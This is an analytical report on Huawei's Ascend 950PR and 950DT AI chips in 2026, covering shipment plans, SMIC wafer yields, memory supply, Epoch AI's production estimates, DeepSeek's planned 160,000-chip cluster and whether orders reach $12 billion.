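In September, Huawei said it would not "expand into the international market in a fully fledged way" because demand in China was so high, according to a Reuters report quoted by Lockwood. *Huawei заявила про дефіцит AI-чипів та прискорення випуску нових поколінь* (2026), a summary of Reuters' reporting in the Ukrainian trade publication Компьютерное Обозрение, goes further and says the shortage forced Huawei to limit deliveries abroad. Huawei's wording rules out a broad expansion, but not individual contracts such as the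 one in Malaysia. Eric Xu also described the decision as temporary.

### Deliveries in the second half of 2026

Huawei would have to ship an average of 125,000 chips a month to deliver all 750,000 between July and December, the period planned for full-scale shipments. The public evidence from these months shows that Ascend 950 systems were in use, but not how many chips customers had received.

In July, Huawei showed a working Ascend 950 SuperPoD to the public for the first time, at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. Its 1,024 chips had a combined speed of 1 exaFLOPS (1,000 PFLOPS) in FP8 and 2 exaFLOPS in FP4, 杨 reported. These rounded figures fit either 950DTs or the faster 950PRs, and one machine at an exhibition is not evidence that Huawei had delivered any to customers.

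On September 7, Bloomberg described the 950 series as still in limited production. Ten days later, Huawei announced that the Ascend 950 had "entered commercial use", and 虎嗅网 wrote that 950 SuperPoDs were in commercial use "at scale". These reports could all be accurate, because a few large customers can use a chip commercially while production is still too low to supply everyone else. But if production was still limited in early September, Huawei was probably behind the pace needed to ship 750,000 chips by the end of the year.

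Huawei had deployed more than 300 SuperPoDs with its 910C chip by September 2025 and more than 1,000 a year later. Each holds up to 384 chips, so the roughly 700 added that year could contain up to about 270,000. Huawei gave no comparable number for the 950 series in its September announcement.

The reports from July to October mention no cancelled orders, and the higher prices and sold-out 910C suggest that customers still wanted more chips than they could get. 虎嗅网 described deliveries within the 950 series as uneven. It also quoted from a record of Xu's conversation with journalists, in which he said Ascend chips were still far from meeting demand in China and urged Huawei's suppliers to work "a bit faster" and "make a bit more".

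## How many can Huawei make?

Huawei designs the 950PR but needs other companies to make it. SMIC produces the compute dies, a Chinese memory maker (probably CXMT) supplies the memory, and a packaging firm joins the parts. A shortage at any of them limits how many finished chips Huawei can sell. Huawei does not publish production figures, so outside estimates combine press reports with assumptions about the suppliers.

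### From wafer to finished chip

Chipmakers print circuits by projecting patterned light onto a coated silicon wafer, and light with a shorter wavelength can print finer lines. TSMC makes its most advanced chips with extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Export controls keep EUV machines out of China, so SMIC's N+3 process uses deep ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres. That wavelength is too long to print the smallest features in one exposure, so SMIC divides a layer's pattern among several exposures, a method called multipatterning. Each exposure takes machine time and must line up precisely with the others.

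N+3 fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, according to Epoch AI, about half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its Rubin chips. Huawei therefore needs about twice as much silicon for the same number of transistors, and larger dies are harder to make without defects.

After SMIC finishes a wafer, testers identify the working dies, and a packaging firm combines these with the other parts. JP Morgan estimates that the whole process, from fresh wafer to packaged processor, takes about eight months, according to Tom's Hardware. It is unclear how much of that time is processing and how much is waiting for other parts. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) assumes another four months between a chip's sale and its first use in a data centre, for a total of about a year.

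| Wafer enters SMIC's factory | Processor finished | Processor in use |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | July 2026 | November 2026 |
| January 2026 | September 2026 | January 2027 |
| April 2026 | December 2026 | April 2027 |
| June 2026 | February 2027 | June 2027 |
| September 2026 | May 2027 | September 2027 |

SMIC had to start the wafers between November 2025 and April 2026 for chips planned for delivery between July and December 2026. Bulk orders came only in the spring, so Huawei had to decide how many wafers to start before it knew how many chips customers would buy.

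Huawei could serve customers who ordered from May 2026 onward by using any wafers it had started beyond its existing orders, giving them chips it had planned for other customers, or finishing dies that still needed memory. Epoch AI assumes five months from the start of an HBM wafer to a finished chip, so extra memory could reach customers sooner than extra compute dies.

The Financial Times reported that two more factories dedicated to Huawei's needs were due to launch later in 2026. At SMIC's pace, a wafer that entered one of them in September would become a processor in May 2027. The newspaper's sources thought production in 2026 could exceed Huawei's projections, but the extra chips would have to come from better yields, faster processing or more memory.

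The next generation also takes up capacity. Epoch AI expects SMIC to make the Ascend 960's compute dies on N+3 too, and Huawei plans to release the 960DT in the first quarter of 2027. To have finished chips by March, SMIC would have had to start those wafers by July 2026, so 950PR orders placed that summer were competing with the 960DT for wafers.

### Yield

If defects fall at random on a wafer, the share of dies without any is e^(−D × A), where D is the number of defects per unit of area and A is the area of the die. Doubling the area squares this share, so if 70% of dies of one size have no defects, only 49% of dies twice as large will have none.

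Epoch AI illustrates this with the Kirin 9020, a Huawei phone processor measuring 137 square millimetres. It assumes that 70% of these dies work, which implies about 0.26 defects per square centimetre. At that density, only 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies would work. The table applies the same density to the compute dies of Huawei's AI chips, using Epoch AI's estimates of their size. The figures for dies per wafer use the same margins that CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, used in its calculation for an earlier Ascend chip.

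| Die | Area | Free of defects | Dies per wafer | Good dies per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirin 9020 | 137 mm² | 70% | About 430 | About 300 |
| Ascend 950 compute die | About 400 mm² | 35% | About 135 | About 48 |
| Ascend 910C compute die | About 665 mm² | 18% | About 75 | About 13 |

These percentages are illustrative. SMIC's real yields are not public. Tom's Hardware reports only that SMIC's 7-nanometre-class process produces substantially fewer good dies per wafer than TSMC's equivalents.

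Each AI chip needs two compute dies, so in this example one wafer is enough for 24 Ascend 950s but fewer than seven 910Cs. A 910C is faster at 16-bit arithmetic, but a wafer of 950s would still provide about twice as much computing power by Epoch AI's measure. The 910C's large dies were less of a problem while Huawei had a supply from TSMC, where yields are better. Huawei depends much more on SMIC for the 950, and Epoch AI thinks that is why Huawei made the 950's dies smaller.

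Splitting the processor into two dies also increases output. A single die of 800 square millimetres would work 12% of the time. With dies of 400 square millimetres, Huawei can discard the faulty 65% and pair up the rest, which yields almost three times as many processors from the same silicon. This works only if testers find the faulty dies before packaging, because a pair of untested dies would also work only 12% of the time.

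The true share of usable dies is probably higher than 35%, because Huawei can switch off faulty cores. Suppose each compute die has 18 core groups, the cores cover 60% of its area, and Huawei needs 16 working groups per die for the 32-core version. A die would then be usable with up to two faulty core groups, but not with any defect in the remaining 40% of its area. At the same defect density, about 64% of dies would be usable. Requiring only 14 groups, as for the Atlas 350, would raise the share to just 66%, because nearly all the remaining losses come from defects outside the cores.

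#### How many wafers the plan requires

Packaging causes losses too, and a failed package is expensive because it usually wastes good compute dies and memory. In its calculations for earlier Ascend chips, Epoch AI assumes that 80% of packages work. At that rate, Huawei would have to assemble about 940,000 packages to ship 750,000 950PRs, and would need about 1.9 million good compute dies.

That takes about 39,000 wafers at 48 good dies per wafer, or about 22,000 if Huawei can use 64% of the dies. SMIC would have had to start between 3,600 and 6,500 wafers a month over the six months from November 2025 to April 2026.

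Tom's Hardware reports that SMIC aims to increase its 7- and 5-nanometre output fivefold in two years, to 100,000 wafers a month. That implies it started at about 20,000, so the 950PR would have needed between a fifth and a third of SMIC's advanced capacity. The plan is feasible on these assumptions, but if SMIC got only half as many good dies from each wafer as in the table, the share would rise to about two thirds.

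Huawei also needs advanced capacity for its phones. CSET described how SMIC's limited 7-nanometre capacity forced Huawei to choose between phone processors and AI chips in an earlier generation. At the yields in the table, ten million phone processors take about 33,000 wafers, almost as many as the whole 950PR plan. Huawei sells tens of millions of phones a year.

### Why memory limits output

Epoch AI considers HBM, rather than SMIC's wafers, the main limit on Huawei's production in 2026. Two Chinese companies, CXMT and the much smaller XMC, are only beginning to make HBM in volume. The semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, whose estimates Epoch AI uses, expects CXMT to be starting 30,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2026, up from 5,000 a year earlier.

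Most of that growth comes too late for chips finished in 2026. With a five-month lag, memory for a processor finished in December has to enter production by July, when CXMT would be only a little over halfway through the increase. Epoch AI's estimate of how many Ascend chips Chinese HBM can support in 2026 would be four times as high if it left out this lag and didn't assume that CXMT reaches 30,000 wafers only at the end of the year.

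The 950PR partly avoids the shortage because it probably uses a cheaper kind of memory, closer to LPDDR. According to SemiAnalysis's figures, only about 9% of CXMT's wafer capacity goes to HBM in 2026, and the rest goes to conventional memory. At 128 GB each, 750,000 950PRs need 96 million GB, which is as much as eight million 12 GB phones and manageable for a large memory maker.

By comparison, Epoch AI expects Huawei to get enough HBM from CXMT and XMC for about 240,000 chips with 96 GB each, or 23 million GB. If the 950PR's memory were HBM after all, Huawei's plan would require more than four times that amount. Huawei would then need large foreign supplies, or Chinese production to grow much faster than Epoch AI expects.

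Conventional memory is also scarce and expensive in 2026. CXMT makes HBM from the same basic kind of wafer, so expanding HBM production leaves less capacity for its other memory. Huawei has to compete with phone and computer makers for the 950PR's memory, but far fewer of them want HBM. Chinese chip designers such as Cambricon, Biren, Baidu and Alibaba do want it, and Epoch AI expects them to take a growing share of CXMT's output.

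### Epoch AI's estimate for 2026

Epoch AI estimates how many chips each source of memory could support and adds up the results. Its median estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million Ascend chips, up from 800,000 in 2025.

| Chip | Number in 2026 | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | Non-HBM memory, probably from CXMT |
| 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled Samsung HBM |
| 950DT | 240,000 | HBM from CXMT and XMC |
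| 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Epoch AI bases its 910C figure on how much HBM Huawei has left. Chinese firms bought about 13 million HBM stacks of 16 GB each before US controls on HBM took effect. Epoch AI assumes that 80% went to Huawei, which would give it 166 million GB. Huawei then made about 300,000 910Bs with 64 GB each and 610,000 910Cs with 128 GB each. If a fifth of packages failed, these chips used up about 122 million GB. The remaining 45 million GB would be enough for another 280,000 910Cs at the same failure rate. Epoch AI adds 150,000 more because it thinks that memory smuggled in during 2025 allowed Huawei to save part of its stockpile.

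Most of this old memory is HBM2E, which is too slow for the 950DT and comes in stacks of the wrong capacity. Huawei therefore has a reason to keep making 910Cs even though it has a newer design.

To estimate smuggling, Epoch AI looks at the monthly revenue of two Samsung memory distributors that are allegedly involved, and treats unusual increases as sales of restricted HBM. It converts the extra revenue into memory at $15 per GB and assigns 80% of that memory to Huawei. Epoch AI calls this part of its estimate "highly speculative".

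Half of Epoch AI's 1.5 million total, the 750,000 950PRs, comes from Tom's Hardware rather than the memory model, and Tom's Hardware took the number from the same press reports about Huawei's shipment plan. Epoch AI itself checked only that CXMT was making enough LPDDR by early 2026 to support "hundreds of thousands" of these chips. That makes the plan plausible, but it would also be consistent with 400,000 chips. Articles that cite the 1.5 million as independent support for the plan therefore count the same sources twice.

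The estimate also assumes Huawei will fulfil the whole plan. If Huawei made only 500,000 950PRs and everything else stayed the same, the total would be 1.25 million.

### Other estimates

The Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, according to Epoch AI. That matches Epoch AI's median estimate, partly because both totals probably include Huawei's own plan for 750,000 950PR chips. The other 750,000 chips in the Journal's figure equal the number that Epoch AI derives from memory supplies, but that estimate is uncertain enough that the exact match is partly luck.

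Another check is Epoch AI's chip sales data, which put total 910C sales at 907,000 by the end of March 2026, according to Cottier and Bye. The memory calculation gives 610,000 910Cs made by the end of 2025. If both figures are right, Huawei sold up to 300,000 in the first quarter of 2026, about two thirds of the 430,000 Epoch AI expects for the year. This would help explain why the 910C had sold out in China by late August.

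US officials have given much lower figures. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary of commerce in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Epoch AI's later estimate for 2025 is four times as high. Part of the difference may come from stockpiled foreign dies and memory, which let Huawei assemble more chips than Chinese factories could have supplied. Officials defending the controls also had a reason to describe Huawei's production as small.

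The Council on Foreign Relations argues that even a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 would not bring Huawei to half of Nvidia's output. That implies Nvidia's output is more than 200 times Huawei's, while Epoch AI puts the gap in 2026 at about 25 times. Epoch AI's figure rises to nearly 200 times if it counts only chips with Chinese-made HBM, which excludes the 950PR and chips that use stockpiled or smuggled memory. The Council may have counted chips in a similar way. The 950PR accounts for a large part of the difference between the two views.

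### Computing power

Chip counts are a poor measure of computing power because one Nvidia chip can do the work of several Ascends. Epoch AI converts each chip into H100-equivalents by dividing its FP8 speed by the H100's 1,979 TFLOPS. The 910C has no native FP8 support, so Epoch AI compares its FP16 speed with the H100's.

By this measure, Huawei's 1.5 million chips amount to 880,000 H100-equivalents and Nvidia's 5.9 million amount to 23 million, so Huawei's output is a little under 4% of Nvidia's. Even at the ends of Epoch AI's confidence intervals most favourable to Huawei, it is only 6%. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) puts the difference at roughly 25 times. Nvidia makes about four times as many chips, and each is nearly seven times as fast on average.

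Epoch AI does not publish a breakdown by chip in the same place, but one is easy to reconstruct using its method. The bandwidth column likewise shows each chip's memory bandwidth divided by the H100's 3.35 TB/s.

| Chip | Number | H100-equivalents each | H100-equivalents in total | Total by memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | 0.51 | 379,000 | 358,000 |
| 910C | 430,000 | 0.79 | 339,000 | 411,000 |
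| 950DT | 320,000 | 0.51 | 162,000 | 382,000 |
| All | 1,500,000 | 0.59 | 880,000 | 1,151,000 |

The 950PR makes up half of the chips, 43% of the computing power and 31% of the memory bandwidth. Its 379,000 H100-equivalents equal about 1.6% of Nvidia's output for the year.

Even this is slightly too high. The total of 880,000 holds only if each 950PR runs at 1 PFLOPS in FP8, the speed of the full design, but Huawei's white paper lists no version that fast. At the 32-core version's rated 919 TFLOPS, 750,000 chips would provide 348,000 H100-equivalents. At the 28-core version's 804 TFLOPS, they would provide 305,000. The true figure depends on how many of each version Huawei makes, which is unknown.

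These details hardly matter for the comparison with Nvidia. If Huawei shipped no 950PRs, its output would fall from about 4% of Nvidia's to about 2%. The difference is large for Chinese customers, because they can buy few of Nvidia's chips.

The 910Cs provide more than a third of Huawei's computing power in 2026, but Epoch AI expects the stockpile used to make them to run out during the year. To produce as much computing power in 2027, Huawei would need about 670,000 more Ascend 950s, or half as many chips that are twice as fast. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese HBM alone would support only about one million H100-equivalents a year by 2028. Chips without HBM, like the 950PR, could add to that, but the published roadmap through 2029 includes no others with such slow memory.

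### Huawei's data centre in Horinger

Satellite images provide evidence that does not depend on unnamed sources. Huawei has a large AI data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, China. Cottier and Bye counted the cooling units on its roofs and used their type and size to estimate how much power the servers can use. They also looked for signs that the equipment was running, such as water vapour above the cooling towers and coloured traces around the fans that show the blades are turning.

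Three of the buildings with dense cooling were running by August 2026. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts their combined capacity at 170 megawatts. Cottier and Bye estimate that they contain about 105,000 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, or 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000.

Satellite images don't show which chips a building contains, so Cottier and Bye inferred the mix from Epoch AI's sales data. They assumed that each building contains the chips Huawei was selling four months before the building opened. A building running by August would contain chips sold by April, before the 950PR was available in quantity. This assumption excludes the 950PR from their estimate, so its absence is not evidence that Huawei was behind schedule.

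Horinger is probably one of the largest AI data centres in China, but it has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee. That implies Colossus 2 has a capacity of about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, more than that of all the Ascend chips Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. The 750,000 950PRs would fill between four and five sites like Horinger.

The first building there known to be meant for the Ascend 950 is still under construction. It will reportedly have room for 100,000 accelerators, and Epoch AI expects it to open in early 2028. Because only about 76% of the racks in the area are in use, Epoch AI estimates that the building will have 76,000 chips, which it assumes will be 950DTs. Future images of other sites may help show how many 950PRs Huawei delivered, but the four-month delay means that chips sold in December 2026 would not start running until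 about April 2027.

### What Huawei says about the shortage

Huawei has publicly commented on the quantity of 950PRs once, without giving a number. At a question-and-answer session on 17 September 2026, Xu said that the quantity on the market was "not very large", according to the transcript in 凤凰网's *徐直军：华为昇腾中国份额已超英伟达* (2026). He added that Huawei could supply only what it could produce, so its sales would depend more on supply than on persuading customers.

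If Huawei had delivered a steady 125,000 chips a month since July, more than 300,000 950PRs would have been on the market by then. Xu may have considered even that small compared with demand. But he had an obvious opportunity to mention a successful start to mass deliveries, and his answer fits better with a slow start. Huawei could still catch up if it delivers most of the chips in the last months of the year.

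A journalist asked Xu which steps in production were holding back output. He answered that China's bottlenecks were basically the same as the world's, because the whole industry had been unprepared for the surge in AI. He said memory companies and makers of optical modules, which link chips by light, could charge high prices because supply was short. He did not name SMIC, HBM or any other process or supplier. His explanation also leaves out the export controls, which Chinese chipmakers face and TSMC does not. It supports Epoch AI's view that memory is a problem, but it doesn't show which kind of memory Huawei lacks.

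Xu expects supply and demand to balance worldwide in about 2029, and perhaps later in China. 虎嗅网's *华为轮值董事长：晟腾中国份额已超英伟达，当前瓶颈是供货* (2026) introduces the same conversation with a more optimistic forecast, that new chips will ease the shortage of Chinese computing power from the end of 2026. Both forecasts could be right, since supply can improve for years and still fall short of demand.

Liao Heng, chief scientist of Huawei's chip design subsidiary HiSilicon, expects six or seven Chinese laboratories to be training models with 10 to 40 trillion parameters within two years. He said that training them takes clusters of roughly 200,000 chips. Six such clusters would need 1.2 million chips, or 80% of the Ascends that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

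## What does the upgraded 950DT add, and who is buying it?

The 950DT uses the same compute design as the 950PR and pairs it with faster memory, which Huawei calls HiZQ 2.0. This memory delivers 4 TB/s, 2.5 times the 950PR's bandwidth. According to Lockwood's summary of Huawei's white paper, the 950DT comes in versions with 36, 32 or 28 core groups and 144 or 96 GB of memory, all with the same bandwidth.

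The last two columns show the 950DTs in two systems Huawei lists, the Atlas 650E server and the Atlas 950 SuperPoD. The speed per chip is Huawei's total for each system divided by its number of chips, and the core counts are derived from these speeds.

| | 950PR, top version | 950DT, top version | 950DT in the Atlas 950 SuperPoD | 950DT in the Atlas 650E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core groups | 32 | 36 | 32 | 28 |
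| FP4, TFLOPS | 1,784 | 2,007 | 1,783 | 1,560 |
| FP8, TFLOPS | 919 | 1,034 | 919 | 804 |
| FP16, TFLOPS | 486 | 547 | 486 | 425 |
| Memory | 128 GB | 144 GB | 96 GB | 96 GB |
| Bandwidth | 1.6 TB/s | 4 TB/s | 4 TB/s | 4 TB/s |
| FP8 operations per byte | 574 | 259 | 230 | 201 |

The top 950DT can perform 259 operations per byte read from memory, so it must apply each weight to about 130 tokens to keep its matrix cores busy, compared with 287 tokens on the 950PR. Decode seldom reaches either number, so memory bandwidth still limits its speed. With the same 40 GB model and 1 GB of KV cache per conversation, a 96 GB 950DT has room for 56 conversations and generates about 42 tokens a second for each, or 2,330 in total, compared with 1,100 for a full 950PR. The 144 GB version has room for 104 conversations and generates about 2,890 tokens a second in total.

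Some training steps also move a lot of data for little arithmetic. After each batch of text, the program updates every parameter. To do this, it reads the weights, the corrections and several running averages from memory, does a few operations on each number and writes the results back. A common method needs 16 bytes per parameter for this, so the data for six billion parameters fill the memory of a 96 GB chip. Reading all of it once takes 0.024 seconds at 4 TB/s and 0.06 seconds at the 950PR's speed.

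### Why Huawei lists 96 GB instead of 144

Xu announced the 950DT with 144 GB in September 2025, but Huawei lists 96 GB per chip for both the Atlas 650E and the SuperPoD. Because the bandwidth is still 4 TB/s, Epoch AI infers that the chip's four HBM stacks probably have eight layers of memory each instead of twelve. Chips sold with one faulty stack would have 108 GB and only 3 TB/s.

Epoch AI connects this to the HBM shortage, because CXMT is more likely to be mass-producing eight-layer stacks than twelve-layer ones. Shorter stacks also reduce the number of memory dies per chip from 48 to 32, so the same supply of dies is enough for 50% more chips.

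The speed is harder to explain than the capacity. Four stacks with a combined speed of 4 TB/s deliver 1 TB/s each, while a standard HBM3 stack delivers about 0.82 TB/s. Either Huawei's suppliers have gone beyond that standard, or HiZQ 2.0 has an unusual connection to the processor. Some early 950DTs may also contain smuggled foreign HBM, which Epoch AI includes in its production model.

The missing 48 GB per chip matters to customers running large models. An Atlas 650E server has eight chips with 768 GB of memory in total, which is too little for the 800 GB of four-bit weights in DeepSeek's V4-Pro. With 144 GB chips, the same server would have 1,152 GB, enough for the weights and the data from many conversations.

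### The two systems

The Atlas 650E is a large air-cooled server that draws up to 14.5 kW. Two linked servers can hold V4-Pro. Huawei sells the server for inference in sectors such as finance and education, where customers may not have liquid cooling.

The Atlas 950 SuperPoD comes in liquid-cooled cabinets of 64 chips. Each cabinet weighs 1.7 tonnes and draws about 100 kW. On its product page, Huawei offers one cabinet or a linked system of up to 1,024 chips, although Xu promised 8,192 in his roadmap. According to Epoch AI, the larger design groups 16 cabinets into a pod of 1,024 chips and joins eight pods with another layer of switches. The largest system on the product page is therefore one pod of the original design.

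The smaller limit probably matters little to customers running inference. One cabinet has 6,144 GB of memory, several times what V4-Pro's weights need. Distant chips in the full design would also have to share parts of the network, and Epoch AI notes that the system works well only if software keeps the heaviest traffic between neighbouring chips. Training a very large model would benefit more from 8,192 linked chips.

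### Using the 950PR and 950DT together

When an operator uses 950PRs for prefill and 950DTs for decode, each group needs a copy of the model's weights. The 950PR computes the first token of the answer at the end of prefill, then sends it to the 950DT along with the KV cache.

Nearly all of this traffic is the cache. Sending 1 GB through a single 56 GB/s UnifiedBus port takes about 0.018 seconds. The model builds its cache one layer at a time, so the 950PR can send finished layers while it calculates the next ones, and the user notices little delay. The two chips must also store the cache in the same number format and layout, which should be easier with two versions of the same design than with a mix of Huawei and Nvidia chips.

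In a long chat, each new prompt includes the previous answer. The 950DT holds the part of the cache for that answer, so the 950PR must either fetch it or calculate it again. A shared store that both groups of chips can read avoids recalculating it. Huawei (2026) announced such a store for its cloud service in June, with room for petabytes of data and direct access from the NPUs.

The right mix of chips depends on the requests. With the 40 GB model, a 950PR can read slightly more than one 10,000-token prompt a second, while a 96 GB 950DT can write nearly five 500-token answers. It therefore takes about four 950PRs to keep one 950DT busy, or just one if the answers are 2,000 tokens long. If 97% of each prompt is already cached, as in DeepSeek's service, one 950PR has enough arithmetic speed to supply about nine 950DTs writing 500-token answers.

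That may be why DeepSeek uses 950DTs for both stages in the service whose figures it published in December. Little prefill work is left when so much of the input is cached, and an operator with only one kind of chip can move machines between the stages as traffic changes.

### What the 950DT costs

Huawei has not published a price. Epoch AI assumes about $20,000, roughly twice the price Reuters' sources gave in March, but says there is no authoritative figure.

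At the March prices, a 950DT cost 40% more than a 950PR. It was the better purchase for decode because it provided about 1.8 times as much memory bandwidth per yuan. For prefill, the buyer would have paid 40% more for roughly the same computing power.

Epoch AI also compares the 950DT with Nvidia's B300, which it prices at roughly $40,000. At that price, both chips provide 0.2 GB/s of memory bandwidth per dollar. The B300 provides 3.4 times as much FP4 arithmetic per dollar, so the 950DT competes on price mainly in decode. The comparison leaves out electricity and software, and Chinese companies cannot freely buy the B300.

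### DeepSeek's plan for 160,000 chips

DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips at a data centre it is building in Inner Mongolia, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). The article summarises an early September Bloomberg report based on people familiar with the matter. Unlike the reports on the 950PR, this one specifies the buyer, chip model and quantity.

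The report describes a plan, although some headlines call it an order. The schedule depends on how many chips Huawei can make, and CBINEWS's *DeepSeek数据中心被曝将采购16万颗昇腾950DT芯片* (2026) adds that delivery of all 160,000 may take more than a year. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* also cites Bloomberg but says that neither the size of the order nor the chip model had been disclosed. That article may be based on an earlier version of the story, or it may mean that the companies themselves had not disclosed these details. DeepSeek has not confirmed the plan.

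The Next Web reports that the site is at Ulanqab and has a planned capacity of roughly one gigawatt. It could partly open in late 2027 or early 2028. If installed in Atlas 950 cabinets, 160,000 chips would fill 2,500 of them and draw about 250 megawatts before cooling, a quarter of the planned capacity. This agrees with TechNode's statement that the chips would provide only part of the site's eventual capacity.

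#### The $2.56 billion estimate

The order is usually valued at $2.56 billion, a figure that appears in AsiaAI.FYI's *DeepSeek's Huawei Order* (2026), an AI-drafted summary of an article on the Taiwanese site TechNews. The figure is exactly 160,000 times $16,000, so someone probably multiplied the reported quantity by an assumed price. BigGo Finance gave the same dollar price in March for the Atlas 350, which contains a 950PR, and that may be where the assumed price came from.

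| Assumed price per 950DT | Cost of 160,000 chips |
|---|---|
| 70,000 yuan (Reuters' sources, March) | 11.2 billion yuan, or about $1.6 billion |
| $16,000 (AsiaAI.FYI) | $2.56 billion |
| $20,000 (Epoch AI's assumption) | $3.2 billion |

These prices are for chips alone, and complete cabinets would cost more. Because delivery is spread over more than a year, Huawei would receive most of the money after 2026.

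#### Inference or training?

DeepSeek wants the Inner Mongolia chips for inference and currently has no plans to train on them, according to TechNode. But The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls* reports that DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that training on domestic chips was a major priority. Liang expected Huawei to start delivering training chips as early as the fourth quarter. Both reports can be right if the training chips go to another site.

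DeepSeek has reason to begin with inference. It tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, according to Epoch AI. Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips. That attempt used older hardware, and the 950DT may do better.

The two companies have since grown closer. CBINEWS writes that they will jointly specify an Ascend SuperPoD suited to long texts, and a person close to DeepSeek said close cooperation with Chinese chipmakers was a priority this year, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek开源昇腾平台生产级推理代码DeepInfer 已承接V4.1 Flash流量* (2026). On 30 September, DeepSeek added Ascend support to several of its public code libraries. Shan and Patel expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's hardware and software by 2028, or even 2027.

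MiniMax has also run a model on the 950DT, but it is not known whether the company bought the chips. 4Paradigm's reported order of Ascend 950s may include some 950DTs.

### Had the 950DT shipped by December 2026?

The 950DT was in commercial use by 1 December 2026, when DeepSeek published its figures from live traffic. That fits Huawei's fourth-quarter date. The figures are better evidence than the anonymous reports about orders because they come from a named customer. They don't show how many chips DeepSeek uses or whether it bought them.

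凤凰网 gives the model name of DeepSeek's machine as 950DT-PC16 UBL128. That name matches neither the Atlas 650E nor the Atlas 950. The 128 may be the number of linked chips, which would be as many as two SuperPoD cabinets hold.

Companies may also be able to rent the chips. Huawei's cloud division planned to start selling time on Ascend 950 clusters in China on 30 September and in other countries on 30 November, according to TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026). This is probably the service that Huawei presented in June, for clusters of more than 100,000 cards and up to 200 exaFLOPS. That is about 2 PFLOPS per card, which matches the 950's advertised FP4 speed. A global launch would let foreign customers use Ascend 950s without importing them. Both dates were announced in advance, so they do not confirm that the service started on time.

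Deliveries of the Atlas 950 SuperPoD are less certain. AsiaOne reported that Huawei had shipped more than 1,000 SuperPoDs to over 370 customers by September, but Wang gave no breakdown and Lockwood attributes them to the 910C generation. Huawei described the Ascend 950 as in commercial use that month, so some customers have probably received an Atlas 950, possibly including DeepSeek. Delivery of the 8,192-chip version is unlikely, since Huawei's product page only lists versions with up to 1,024 chips.

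### Should buyers wait for the Ascend 960?

The 960DT, due in the first quarter of 2027, would follow the 950DT by only about one quarter. The 960PR is due in the third quarter. In his roadmap, Xu promised that the 960 would have twice the 950's computing power, memory and bandwidth. ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026) cites an article in The Register for the 960DT's 288 GB of memory and 9.6 TB/s of bandwidth. Lockwood could not trace the 288 GB figure to Huawei, but it is plausible, since Huawei's planned Atlas 960E system has up to one petabyte of HBM for 4,096 chips, or about 250 GB each.

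A chip's release date doesn't reliably show when customers can get it in quantity. Xu said there were still few 950PRs on the market six months after launch. If supply of the 960DT lags its release by a similar amount, the chip will be scarce until at least the autumn of 2027.

Each 960DT would also need 288 GB of HBM, enough for three 950DTs with 96 GB each. In the SuperPoD version, those three would together provide 12 TB/s of memory bandwidth and 2.8 PFLOPS in FP8, more than the 960DT's 9.6 TB/s and 2 PFLOPS. As long as memory limits production, Huawei would get more total computing power from the 950DT.

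Waiting is expensive for a company that already has more users than it can serve. At DeepSeek's off-peak prices, a busy 950DT brings in 117.9 yuan an hour, or about 255,000 yuan over three months, which is more than twice the chip's price if $16,000 is about right. Much of this revenue would go on electricity, the rest of the system and model development, and no chip is busy all the time. Even at a third of that revenue, a three-month delay would cost about 85,000 yuan per chip.

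DeepSeek's Ulanqab site will not open before late 2027. Both 960 chips should be out by then, so DeepSeek could ask for them in place of some of the 950DTs. Buyers of the 950PR have less reason to wait, since its direct successor is not due until the third quarter.

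## Do the orders add up to $12 billion?

The orders can add up to $12 billion, but only if Huawei's other AI chips are included. No report gives the total value of the orders, so the only way to check the forecast is to multiply the reported or estimated numbers of chips by their prices. Depending on the assumptions, the result for 2026 ranges from about $8 billion to $16 billion.

The exchange rate makes a small difference. Yicai's *Huawei’s First-Half Profit Falls by Over a Third on Record R&D Spending* (2026) converts Huawei's half-year revenue at about 6.72 yuan to the dollar, so $12 billion is 81 billion yuan. At the rate of about 7.2 used to convert the 950PR's March price, it would be 86 billion yuan.

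### Revenue from the 950PR

The table multiplies Huawei's shipment plan of 750,000 chips by each of the reported prices, at 6.72 yuan to the dollar.

| Price per chip | Revenue in yuan | Revenue in dollars | Share of $12 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 yuan (March) | 37.5 billion | $5.6 billion | 47% |
| 60,000 yuan (March price plus 20%) | 45 billion | $6.7 billion | 56% |
| 70,000 yuan (premium version, March) | 52.5 billion | $7.8 billion | 65% |
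| 80,000 yuan (October) | 60 billion | $8.9 billion | 74% |
| 111,000 yuan (Atlas 350 card) | 83 billion | $12.4 billion | 103% |

If the 950PR accounts for most of the $12 billion, it has to bring in more than $6 billion, or about 53,800 yuan per chip. The March price is too low for that, but the price after the first 20% increase is high enough. The 70,000 yuan price that RTHK reported was probably for the 950DT, so it should not count as the upper end of the 950PR's price range.

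Huawei collects value-added tax for the government, so the tax is not part of its revenue. If the reported prices include the 13% tax, the average price needed to reach $12 billion rises to about 60,800 yuan, slightly more than the price after the first increase.

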